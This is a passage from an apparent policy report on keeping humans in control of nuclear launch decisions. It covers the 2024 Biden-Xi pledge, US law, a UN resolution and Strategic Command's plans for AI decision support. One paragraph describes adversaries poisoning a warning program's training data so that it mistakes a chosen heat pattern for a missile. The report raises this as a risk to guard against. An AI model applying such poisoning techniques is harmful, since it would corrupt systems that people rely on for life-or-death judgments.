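Michael Sheridan, a biographer of Xi, argues by contrast in CEPA's *China, the US, and Averting Nuclear Gotterdammerung* that casual talk in Moscow about using nuclear weapons in Ukraine had rattled the Chinese leadership and made it more willing to deal with the West. He cites a phone call in late 2022 in which Biden asked Xi to warn Vladimir Putin against nuclear use, and says Xi responded. The two accounts are compatible, because Xi could have disliked the Russian threats and still hesitated to break publicly with Putin. But the threats began long before China refused the Seoul text,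 so they do not explain why Xi accepted the principle in November and not in September.

The American election is another possible reason. The Chinese overview says that the conversation focused partly on managing differences during the transition, and Xi said he was ready to work with Biden's successor. Agreeing on a friendly sentence with a departing president would have been an easy way to show that cooperation was possible. No source confirms that Xi reasoned this way, and the shorter wording and the presidential setting may have mattered just as much.

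### Reception

News agencies, including Reuters, reported the statement as a first (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2024, *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons*). GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* called it a big victory for Biden, after China had reportedly resisted any nuclear arms talks for months. VOVWorld's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024), from Vietnam's state radio, noted that it was unclear whether further talks or action would follow.

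The case for taking the statement seriously depends on how little else the two countries had agreed on about nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) reports that China was still refusing to discuss the growth of its arsenal in May 2026. Sullivan called the Lima agreement "a breaking of the seal" that proved the two governments could do something about AI. Meserole had hoped from the beginning of the Track II dialogue that AI rules would develop as nuclear rules had, first between the two leading powers and then among everyone else. On this view, the precedent matters more than the exact wording, and a narrow sentence that both presidents accepted was worth more than a broad one that China refused.

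On a sceptical view, the promise required neither side to give anything up. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) reported that the United States had repeated its own, stronger policy in a memorandum on 24 October, and Sullivan himself said nobody was about to give AI the decision. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that neither country's restraint depended on the other's, and that the governments had negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. They mean this as praise and suggest it as a model for later talks, with each side doing what it already thought sensible and saying so. But it also means the statement probably did not change what any officer or engineer in either country was doing.

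The negotiations took more than a year, most likely because the promise carried political risks for Xi. It could annoy Moscow and invite questions about China's command system, though it did not require him to change that system.

Both views can be right, since a precedent matters little until it is used. The early signs were poor. In April 2025, *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) still proposed that Washington launch an official dialogue on military AI to build on Lima. That October, Mennesson and Harjani (2025), in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, found that both countries were still opaque about the role of AI in their nuclear command systems. Trump and Xi did not agree to a new government dialogue on AI until May 2026.

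The promise might matter more if either government were tempted to automate a launch, because its leader would have to break a president's public commitment. But that would restrain a government only if it expected to be found out, and nothing agreed in Lima would help the other side detect a violation.

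## Attempts to bind governments through US law, the United Nations and the 2026 summits

The Lima statement left each government to judge its own compliance. A statute can remove that discretion by specifying who must obey and what happens if they don't. An international text usually cannot, but other governments can quote it. Members of Congress and UN diplomats have written several texts on human control since 2023, and Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in 2026. Congress did not pass the only proposal that carried anything like a penalty.

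### Congress and the money for an automated launch

In April 2023 Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, all Democrats, and Representative Ken Buck, a Republican, introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would have barred federal spending on using an autonomous weapon system without "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon or to select or engage targets for launching one. Unlike the Lima texts, the bill defined its main phrase, which meant human control of the selection and engagement of targets and of the time, place and manner of use.

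A spending ban is a strong restraint because the Pentagon cannot operate a system without paying for it. An official who spends money that Congress has withheld may lose their job or, for a knowing violation, face prosecution, so officials other than the president would have had a personal reason to refuse to fund a banned system. The bill would have ruled out an American version of the crewless trigger that Surikov's team designed for Perimeter. It would probably also have ruled out Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, in which software chooses among responses that a president approved in advance.

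Of the five stages, the bill covered execution and, through its wording on selecting targets, the decision. It would have done much less about the earlier stages, because the ban applied to weapon systems, and a program that classifies a radar track as a missile is not one. A program that ranked targets for the president would also have been legal, as long as the president then made the choice.

The sponsors described the bill as a way to turn existing Pentagon policy into law. The strongest argument for doing so is that a new president can rewrite the Nuclear Posture Review alone but needs Congress to repeal a statute. Neither chamber passed the bill, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

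Congress did pass a milder measure on AI and nuclear weapons, section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024, about five weeks after Lima. According to ETO's *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act*, an entry in a Georgetown University project's database of AI laws, the policy is that AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards, affect how weapon systems function, or alter the way forces validate messages from their commanders. The requirement of "positive human actions" for a president's decisions to use nuclear weapons must also remain intact.

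Most of Section 1638 concerns the last steps before a launch. Its provisions on weapons working as designed and crews checking that an order is genuine apply to execution, and its provision on positive human actions applies to both the decision and its execution. The section therefore covers execution, which the Lima texts omit, but it does not require a person at the detection, assessment or advice stage. According to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, an announcement by Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the section, the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications and leaves final authorisation to people. Encode also calls it the first American policy on AI in nuclear command, but it is at most the first in statute, because Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI had already restated the human-control policy.

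The section applies to the government's own use of AI, but it creates no offence, withholds no money and gives nobody a way to enforce it. Its heading begins "Sense of Congress", the usual label for an expression of opinion, and its operative part is a statement of policy, which courts rarely enforce. Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* described it as directing that nuclear weapons "must remain under meaningful human control". The section's own wording is weaker, since it says what AI should not do.

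If Strategic Command bought software that weakened a safeguard, Congress could hold hearings, cut the programme's budget or pass a stricter law. These powers matter because the department needs new money every year. But legislators would first have to find out what the software did, and most details in that part of the military are classified.

### The General Assembly's demand

In July 2025, Mexican diplomats began consultations on a UN resolution about AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over these systems, whether or not they use AI, until nuclear weapons no longer exist.

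The demand covers the whole NC3 system, and therefore all five stages. It also omits the word "critical", which made the 2022 Western pledge easy to interpret loosely. On paper it is broader than either the Lima statement or section 1638. However, oversight of a system is a looser standard than approval of each step. Officers who supervise a warning program and can switch it off arguably maintain oversight of it, even if they cannot tell why it has classified a track as a missile.

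A second paragraph urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that their command systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The Assembly did not explain what it means to initiate a decision. For example, in June 1980 a faulty chip set off conference calls among officers, but the calls did not reach the president. Lawyers could disagree about whether the machine had initiated a decision or whether anyone had made a decision at all. The paragraph also asks these states to describe their safeguards to other governments, but only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". On a strict reading, "nuclear-weapon States" means only the five recognised powers, which leaves out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

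The preamble takes note of the Lima sentence and places it "in the context of the development of artificial intelligence technology in the military field", a link to AI that the English sentence lacks. It also quotes the broader Western promise about informing and executing decisions, but attributes it only to France and the United Kingdom, although the United States had made it with them in 2022. The resolution gives no reason for leaving out the United States, but Mexico may have been unsure whether the Trump administration still stood by the wording.

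The resolution uses the word "demands", but the Assembly's resolutions on such matters are recommendations. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but each of the five recognised nuclear powers has a veto there. A government that ignored the resolution would face only criticism. Mexico's delegate told the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, that the text created no new mechanism and would cost nothing. These assurances probably won some votes, but without a mechanism nobody has the job of checking compliance.

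Egypt voted in favour but complained, in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), that Mexico had made the text much less ambitious in an effort to win over the nuclear powers, which then refused to support it.

### How the nuclear-armed states voted

None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution. RSIS lists their votes and summarises several of their reasons.

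| State | Vote | Reasons on record |
|---|---|---|
| France, United Kingdom, United States | Against | The text does not reflect the benefits AI could bring to NC3 |
| Russia | Against | Premature; nuclear-armed states should discuss it first; no agreed definitions |
| North Korea | Against | Did not mention AI when it explained its votes on 30 October |
| Israel | Against | Explained other votes on 30 October and 3 November, but not this one |
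| China | Abstained | Similar to those of the other nuclear-weapon states, according to RSIS |
| India | Abstained | AI could improve NC3; key concepts need more discussion |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Ignores AI risks outside NC3 and differences between states |

France delivered the three Western governments' joint explanation on 31 October, after the committee vote. Their complaint is accurate, since the resolution mentions AI's opportunities mainly for checking that states have disarmed, and never for warning a president of an attack. But other governments made much the same complaint and voted yes. Australia's delegate, in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), asked for more balance and more reference to opportunities. Switzerland wanted the text to show more fully how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan, which depends on American nuclear protection,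 abstained for the sake of balance.

A lack of balance therefore seems too minor a reason to vote against the resolution, especially for two governments whose own promise it quotes. RSIS suggests that the nuclear powers wanted to stop even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. Such expectations would most obviously have come from the paragraph on publishing policies and reporting on them, whereas the 2022 pledge had required nothing new of the Western three.

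The United States also objected to the UN's involvement. In the same session it opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general, though it had voted for a similar one in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the US delegation warned against a "global governance regime" that would centralise control over a critical technology. The Assembly adopted the companion resolution by 167 votes to 5. According to the United Nations, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. France and the United Kingdom did not oppose it, so their objection concerned nuclear weapons in particular.

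The companion resolution had a modest practical result, an "informal exchange" on military AI among governments and private organisations in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. It was the first such gathering under UN auspices, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

Russia gave the most detailed objection on 30 October. Its delegate said that governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, and that any commitment made without such definitions would be speculative and open to many interpretations. The delegate also thought it counterproductive to separate nuclear AI from the rest of strategic stability, the balance that discourages a first strike, and said that discussion should take place mainly among states with nuclear weapons.

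The point about definitions is hard to dismiss, and it applies equally to the Lima statement. Supporters of stronger rules also make it. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), an Arms Control Today editorial, the disarmament advocate Daryl Kimball concedes that the human-in-the-loop principle has no agreed definitions or accountability mechanisms. Kimball sees this as a reason to negotiate, while Russia sees it as a reason to wait. Waiting would be easier to defend if Russia had offered to start the talks it wants among nuclear-armed states, but it made no such offer in this statement. Its position fits Alex Brideau's view that Moscow would rather bargain over the issue.

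India's delegate said on 3 November that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons. Like the Lima text, this statement covers only the decision itself. India also argued that AI could strengthen nuclear command and that governments should not stigmatise a whole technology. Still, this was a step beyond March 2024, when Depp found no Indian statement on human control. The statement was unilateral, so India could change it without consulting anyone.

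Pakistan objected that the resolution was too narrow and too uniform. According to RSIS, it wanted the text to cover AI risks beyond NC3, and to recognise that states manage their command systems and disclose information about them in different ways. Kimball worries that AI-guided weapons could attack nuclear infrastructure and provoke a nuclear reply. He writes that India attacked such infrastructure in its 2025 war with Pakistan, though an Indian air force officer denied at the time that India had hit a suspected storage site. A rule about Pakistan's command software would not restrict Indian drones. Pakistan's objection to uniform rules may reflect a smaller power's reliance on secrecy, because an enemy that knows how a small force receives its orders may be able to cut it off.

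North Korea's delegate spent the debate defending the country's right to nuclear weapons, but a law the country adopted in September 2022 is more relevant. The law gives Kim Jong Un command of the nuclear forces and provides for a strike, "automatically and immediately", if an enemy attack endangers the system that commands them. "Automatically" may mean that officers would carry out a plan Kim had already approved, much as American generals could have done in the Cold War. It may also mean that a machine would launch the strike, as with Surikov's rejected trigger. The law does not specify which, and a promise that a human will make the decision would not resolve the ambiguity, because Kim could say he made the decision when he approved the plan.

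### The treaty conference of 2026

The General Assembly had asked meetings of treaty parties to develop common understandings about human control. The obvious place to do this was the conference that reviews the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which all five recognised nuclear powers attend. The 2026 conference ended in May without consensus, as those of 2015 and 2022 had. These conferences adopt final documents by consensus, so a single objection can block a draft, including anything in it on AI.

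A final document would have committed the five nuclear-weapon states only politically, since it does not amend the treaty. It would have bound the other four nuclear-armed states even less. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Pakistan told the First Committee in October 2025 that it was not bound by any conclusion of a review conference, and India said there was no question of its joining as a non-nuclear state. An agreement on human control through this treaty would therefore have left out India and Pakistan, which had fought a war in 2025.

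### Trump and Xi in Washington

The United States and China are the two parties to the Lima statement, so their presidents could have strengthened it more by repeating it than the UN could have with another vote. Trump and Xi had several chances to do so, including their meetings at the White House on 24 September and in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November, which followed their May agreement on an AI dialogue.

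In Washington, Xi said the two countries had the responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that the two leaders were for the first time jointly addressing warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper took as a sign that he would continue to oppose guardrails.

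In Washington, Xi reused two words from the Lima statement, but he applied them to the development of AI rather than the decision to use nuclear weapons. Human control over AI development could mean anything from testing chatbots to keeping a model from acting against its operators. A government could fully honour that promise and still let software assess a missile attack alone, if it considered the software to be under its control.

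After the September meeting the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The channel could matter more than a restated principle, because it could give a Chinese officer who sees an American drone behaving strangely someone in Washington to call. A phone call to NORAD was enough to expose the false alarm of June 1980, but the Chinese officer has no comparable contact. The channel would help only if it covered military systems and someone answered within minutes. Chinese officials have often left American calls unanswered during military incidents.

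### The agreement Bessent described in Shenzhen

The strongest claim about human control in 2026 came from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI and counted the agreement among the trip's major achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes several versions of it from the same interview:

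- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- No major military operation should be launched "without a human being involved".

The first version would cover any choice that a military program makes, so it might apply to the software that classifies missile tracks. The others apply only to "major" actions, and Bessent did not say what counts as major. All the versions are broader than the Lima statement in that they also cover conventional weapons, such as a drone that attacks a submarine carrying nuclear missiles.

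The second and third versions require less of the human than the Lima texts do. The Lima texts refer to control, whereas Bessent spoke of involvement, and a duty officer who presses a key when told to is involved without controlling the decision. The warning chain with no people in it would pass both later versions, as it does the Lima test.

The evidence for the agreement is also weaker than it was after Lima, when the two governments published separate accounts containing the same ten words. After Shenzhen, no published statement contained the agreement that Bessent described, and Bessent is not responsible for military policy. Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details. China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which is Xi's phrase from Washington and not a rule about military operations. Bessent did say "when it says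 that both sides agree", as though quoting a document. He may have been speaking loosely, or the two sides may have an unreleased text, which could still guide officials who have read it. But if a Chinese unit used an autonomous weapon in a major attack, the only public evidence of the agreement that Washington could cite would be Bessent's interview.

There is no public record of Trump and Xi repeating the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons in Washington or Shenzhen. Bessent's words would logically cover a nuclear launch, which is a major military operation, but the reported interview does not mention nuclear weapons. The most formal repetition of the sentence since 2024 is therefore in the General Assembly's resolution, which the United States voted against and on which China abstained. Neither government is known to have withdrawn the sentence. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December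 at the G20 summit in Miami.

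## US Strategic Command's plans for AI decision support and whether the pledge limits them

In October 2024, the month before Biden and Xi met in Lima, Gen. Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, told a defence intelligence conference that AI could help to modernise the system that controls American nuclear forces. He said AI "will enhance our decision-making capabilities" but must never make the decisions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. The Lima statement also reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for humans, but it did not address the software that Cotton wanted to use before that decision.

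### What the command says it wants

Cotton's first Air Force job was commanding a missile crew at Minot, where he waited for a possible launch order, according to *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3*, a transcript from the Washington think tank CSIS. In August 2024 he told reporters that his headquarters had no computer like the fictional automated launch system in the 1983 film *WarGames*. The Washington Times (2024) reports that he did want AI to help people analyse large amounts of surveillance and intelligence data.

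Cotton's October speech was more ambitious. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that he called for making NC3 more resilient, partly by introducing AI and machine learning. He cited growing threats, an overwhelming flow of sensor data and the danger of cyberattack. Saltini and Pan add that he expected AI to automate data collection and speed up data sharing with allies.

Some people took Cotton's speech as a plan to let a computer start a nuclear war. Days after the Lima meeting, he replied that this was "absolutely not what I said", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss* reports. He was right, because he had proposed using AI for detection, assessment and advice, and leaving the launch decision to a person.

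In March 2025 Cotton told a Senate subcommittee that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. Shanahan quotes the testimony as an example of the public commitment every nuclear power should make. But Cotton was also promising faster decisions, and critics of AI in nuclear command worry about speed as much as accuracy. Cotton knew of their concerns, and Saltini and Pan quote him calling for research into the "cascading effects of AI models" and the indirect ways AI might enter nuclear decisions.

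Adm. Richard Correll, who now leads the command, has described AI mainly as part of the threat. At the same conference in August 2026, he said that AI, autonomy and precision weapons were changing the strategic environment, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander*. Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026) reports that he also warned in the speech that AI and social media spread the effects of a war far beyond the battlefield. Cotton's statements therefore remain the more specific guide to what the command wants AI to do.

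### Planned, in development and in service

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* says that "simpler forms of AI" already operate in areas including early-warning sensors, and that decision support may follow as confidence grows. Some people call any automated rule AI, so these simpler forms may just be the kind of heat thresholds that programmers have written for decades.

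Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026) that nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work continued in areas such as protecting NC3 from hackers, but the department was concentrating on intelligence analysis, planning, operations and office work.

| Use | Stage | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Simple AI in warning sensors | Detection | In service, according to the Federation of American Scientists |
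| Cybersecurity of NC3 | Supports all five | Under way in June 2026, according to Scharre and Depp |
| Sorting real missile tracks from false ones | Detection, assessment | In development in 2024, according to Agahi |
| Combining satellite, radar and intelligence data | Assessment | Plans announced by September 2026, according to Agahi |
| Decision support for commanders | Advice | Stated intention, 2024 and 2025 |
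| Ordering a launch | Decision | Ruled out by Cotton |

The public record has the least information about testing. The track-sorting software from the contractor Northrop Grumman was probably the closest to a trial, but Agahi describes it only as under development. She says the plan to combine data came from the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that wants software to find connections human analysts might miss.

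Cotton's October speech looks like evidence against Shanahan's view that no nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Shanahan's view is more accurate about the systems then in service than about what commanders wanted.

AI decision support may also change faster than the plans for it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command Control Communications* (2025) describes a shift from narrow programs to "agentic" tools, which plan and carry out long tasks by themselves. Companies already use teams of these tools to generate scenarios and recommendations for executives. A commander who asked for help with data in 2024 might receive a written recommendation a few years later.

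### What outsiders know about China

Yuan finds little public information about AI in China's nuclear forces. The evidence mostly concerns the Chinese military as a whole, which is working on decision-support systems, software that gives commanders a single picture of air, sea and space, and programs that select and track targets. The military's analysts expect AI to speed up decisions and responses, much as Cotton did. This evidence of intentions and research interests does not establish that a Chinese nuclear warning centre relies on machine learning.

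Chinese analysts still have fairly low trust in AI, Yuan reports, and insist that people must remain central. They fear shorter decision times, errors that nobody can explain, and escalation after someone has tampered with the data. Official policy is less specific. A government white paper of November 2025 says that humans must bear "the ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" must stay under human control. Like the Chinese ambassador's call for human control in 2024, it covers weapons but not early-warning software, so China could automate much of its warning network without departing from it.

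Chinese analysts worry that American AI could find China's mobile launchers and submarines, which would weaken its ability to retaliate after a first strike. That would strengthen the case in Beijing for launching missiles on warning of an attack, before they could be destroyed, and so for software that can quickly establish whether an attack is real.

RSIS noted in October 2025 that the main US and Chinese AI policies left out nuclear command. It could not tell whether the omission was due to inattention or a deliberate effort to keep an advantage.

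### Two readings of the promise

On a narrow reading, the Lima statement covers only the launch decision, so a government complies as long as a person gives the order, even if machines detect the attack, assess it and advise the leader. RSIS reads the text this way and distinguishes the launch decision from the use of AI in NC3, which it says both governments have been exploring.

The history supports the reading that the pledge does not restrict decision support. In 2024 the Seoul summit had just adopted a wider formula, which covered actions "informing" the decision, and China had declined it. Cotton defended AI in his command within days of the Lima meeting and gave no sign that the statement had changed his plans. If the two presidents had meant to restrict decision support, one would expect some official to have said so.

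On the broad reading, a president who knows only what software has supplied may give the order without controlling the decision, just as a blindfolded driver who follows a passenger's instructions turns the wheel without determining where the car goes. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* also argues from history that a human in the loop has in practice meant someone who would "verify and analyze the information" from the command system as well as decide on a launch.

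That usage is better evidence about the 2022 American policy than about the Lima statement, because only the policy refers to a human "in the loop". *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* finds it unclear whether even that phrase covers the assessment of warning data.

If the broad reading means that leaders lack control whenever they depend on information others have assembled, then no president has ever controlled a launch decision. A more defensible version is that a leader controls the decision only if someone between the sensor and the leader can discover that the information is wrong and report it in time.

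The narrow reading fits the Lima text better, although the broad reading better explains why anyone would want the promise.

### Replacing Petrov with a classifier

In 1983 Petrov judged a satellite alarm to be false and told his superiors so. Suppose a government bound by the Lima statement replaces the officer in such a post with a classifier, a machine-learning program that sorts its inputs into categories, here "attack" and "false alarm". The president is still the only person who can order a launch. One night the satellites again pick up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

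If the engineers trained the classifier on enough such reflections, it rejects the alarm within seconds and does better than a worried officer. Otherwise, it may mistake the bright spots for missile exhaust and report an attack with 99 per cent confidence. Petrov doubted the alarm mainly because he believed the Americans would not start a war with five missiles, a judgment that did not come from the infrared data. A programmer could add a rule that discounts small attacks, but the program would then also discount a real strike on the country's leaders by a few missiles.

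On the narrow reading, the US government has kept its pledge in both cases, and would have kept it even if the president had only two minutes to decide and no one else to consult.

On the broad reading, humans keep control after the loss of one person if officers at the next command post can see the raw sensor data and call a radar site. If those officers see only the classifier's output and its confidence score, nobody in the chain has grounds to contradict it, and the president's control is mostly formal. The Western pledge of 2022 would probably rule out the second arrangement, since a government could hardly claim that the only check between a satellite and its top commanders is not critical.

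The test is awkward for the broad reading because it depends on who can check the machine, not on how often the machine is wrong. Its result is therefore the same whether the classifier is better or worse than Petrov. A country could pass the test by staffing the post with tired, badly trained officers and be in more danger than a country that had automated the post well.

### How an error could reach the president

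Critics describe several routes by which AI could mislead a leader who still makes the decision.

Shanahan's first concern is that an error in one system will spread to others. For example, a satellite program might mistake a reflection for a launch. A radar program would use the satellite's report to decide where to look and how much weight to give a faint signal, and might then identify a piece of orbital debris as the missile. Another program would calculate where the missile will land, and a language model would write a briefing in which satellite and radar agree. The officer reading it would see confirmation from two kinds of sensor, which the American system relies on, but the radar result would have come partly from the satellite's mistake.

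An example with invented numbers illustrates how much protection this removes. If each sensor independently gives a false alarm on one occasion in 1,000, both do so together once in a million occasions. If the radar program instead accepts half of the satellite's false alarms, both agree on a false attack once in 2,000 occasions. Testing each program separately would not reveal the problem, because each may work as designed. Shanahan points out that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and that no existing simulation can reproduce the whole network in a real crisis.

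A second danger is that faster software could leave less time to question a warning. If a program cut the assessment of an attack from ten minutes to two, the president could receive the eight minutes saved, but planners could also start the emergency conference earlier, and advisers could begin to expect an earlier decision. In June 1980, officers used the first minutes of the alarm to compare their screens with the sensors and to telephone NORAD. If a finished assessment had already reached the president, those calls would have come after the discussion of options had begun.

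Radar cannot detect a warhead until it rises above the horizon, and software cannot make that happen sooner. Until then, a faster assessment relies on satellites alone, so a leader may hear a confident conclusion earlier without any more independent evidence for it.

The nearest examples come from conventional war. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace the people who have to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Agahi cites the 28 February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning against relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. American forces had used AI in that war to identify targets much faster.

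The hidden influence on briefings that Shanahan warns about could begin in an ordinary intelligence office. GovCIO reports that Strategic Command relies on data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Suppose that during a war over Taiwan an image-recognition program mistakes a column of trucks for mobile missile launchers leaving their base. An analyst includes the sighting in a daily summary, and a second analyst, who sees only the summary, writes in an agency report that China is dispersing its nuclear forces. Hours later a radar picks up an ambiguous track. The officers who assess it take it more seriously than they otherwise would because they have read that China is preparing to fire.

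Shanahan considers such indirect influence "all but certain", regardless of what governments decide about NC3 itself. He cites Project Maven, the Pentagon's long-running effort to apply AI to intelligence, as one possible source.

AI bought for missile defence could also contribute to the attack assessment a president uses when deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons. In his answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, Correll said that Strategic Command was working with US Space Command on the needs of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, including its warning and attack assessment. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior officers want AI in the shield's command system.

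The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes "left of launch" operations, which use sabotage, cyberattacks or air strikes to stop an enemy's missiles before they take off, and argues that AI is increasingly part of the systems that predict a launch. A mistaken prediction would be harder to expose than a false missile track, because no missile is supposed to be in the air yet, so an empty radar screen could not disprove it. An attack on another country's launchers might also provoke a nuclear reply.

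Finally, an enemy could mislead the software on purpose. Yuan describes Chinese concerns that opponents or third parties might contaminate training data so that a program misclassifies its inputs. For instance, they could add examples that train a warning program to associate a harmless heat pattern with a particular missile, then produce that pattern during a crisis. Shanahan worries more about the people around the machines. He imagines fabricated video of a political leader, or floods of tailored false messages that distort the indicators analysts watch for signs of war. Selective data similarly distorted the Soviet program VRYAN, though that data came from the Soviet side.

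### The replies

Better warning software could also prevent false alarms. Agahi suggests that AI could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or notice when a sensor is behaving oddly. A program that detects odd behavior might have caught the June 1980 fault, although the program engineers added at the time to catch a repeat failed.

Herbert Lin, the Stanford researcher who wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, thinks AI would have made the false alarm of November 1979 worse. He argues that a program judging whether an attack was under way would "almost certainly" have accepted the test data as real, because realistic test data look like an attack. This is true of a program that received only what NORAD's computers displayed, but one connected to the direct sensor feeds could have detected that they didn't match the display, as the officers did.

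Lin also suggests that a use of AI is less risky if people have time to review the output and can compare it with a known truth. Governments test missiles regularly, so engineers can find out whether a program recognises a rocket. They have no real nuclear attack to check it against, and judging an enemy's intentions is harder still. By these standards, the software in Cotton's plans that filters out false tracks is easier to defend than a program that recommends a response within minutes.

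Another reply is that people make mistakes too. Shanahan grants this, and the needless alerts of June 1980 are an example. Saltini and Pan add that an officer may distrust a reliable machine and hesitate when speed matters. But if every post runs the same program, they may all receive the same wrong answer at the same time, and nobody would have different evidence to correct it.

The most practical argument for a narrow promise is that governments will accept it. Scharre and Depp call the Lima statement a "valuable first step", though they say much work remains. Lin thinks a wider agreement would be impossible to verify, because an inspector would have to see the code actually running on a computer, and a determined government could disguise the code's purpose. Interest in general rules has also declined. Yuan cites a February 2026 report that the United States, like China, had stayed out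 of a joint declaration on military AI.

This is a good reason to have made the promise, but it does not show that the promise limits decision support. Lin concludes that each government will have to restrain itself. In the United States, that restraint rested largely on the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. According to RSIS, Trump decided not to write a new review, although every administration since 1994 had written one, which leaves some doubt about how far the 2022 sentence still guides the Pentagon.

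### When a human signature makes a bad system acceptable

The pledge might even do harm. Saltini and Pan argue that human-in-the-loop commitments "create a false sense of security" because a nuclear power can follow a fixed rule and believe it has met its duty to reduce risk, no matter how likely an accident still is. They would rather judge a command system by its chance of causing an accidental launch.

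Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher who studies how governments use algorithms, found the same problem in civilian government. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that rely on people to supervise software in public agencies. Green concluded that people generally cannot do the checking these policies expect, so the policies make faulty software look acceptable and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm it does.

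A rule requiring human control could make it easier to buy an unreliable program for nuclear command. If testers found that a program for ranking the president's options was unreliable in unusual situations, that would be a reason to reject it without such a rule. With the rule, an official could write that a person reviews every recommendation, and buy it anyway. In a crisis, a president with three minutes to decide might then pick the option at the top of the list. If the choice proved disastrous, investigators could truthfully report that a human made it. Petrov suspected that the investigators of 1983 had also wanted a human to blame.

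Cotton's exchange with his critics offers some support for this worry. The public alarm in 2024 was about a machine deciding to launch, so he could answer it fully by saying that a human would decide, without addressing how reliable the other software would be. This is a single episode, though, and Cotton was replying to the accusation people had made. Scharre and Depp's account is also evidence against the idea that the promise has hastened adoption, since it describes nuclear uses of AI as a low priority at the Pentagon a year and a half after Lima.

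Green's argument may nevertheless apply more strongly to nuclear weapons than to the agencies in the study. A welfare office uses its software every day, and people it treats wrongly can complain, sue or talk to a reporter. A program designed to advise a president during a nuclear attack may never be used in one, so there would be no record of its mistakes with which to challenge the assurance that a human is in control.

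## Evidence on how people use machine advice and how language models act in war games

No officer has ever had to decide whether to believe an AI program during a nuclear attack, so there is no direct evidence of how well people would check one. The closest evidence comes from air defence crews who shot down the wrong aircraft, experiments in which people identify aircraft with a machine's advice, and war games in which language models play. None of it comes from a nuclear command system, but it gives some idea of how people err when a machine advises them and what a language model might recommend.

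### Two shootdowns

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis system, a network of radars and computers for air defence, collected largely correct data. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Aegis detected the airliner's civilian identification signal soon after takeoff. But an operator had picked up a military-type signal from a plane still on the ground at the same airport and mistakenly attributed it to the airliner.

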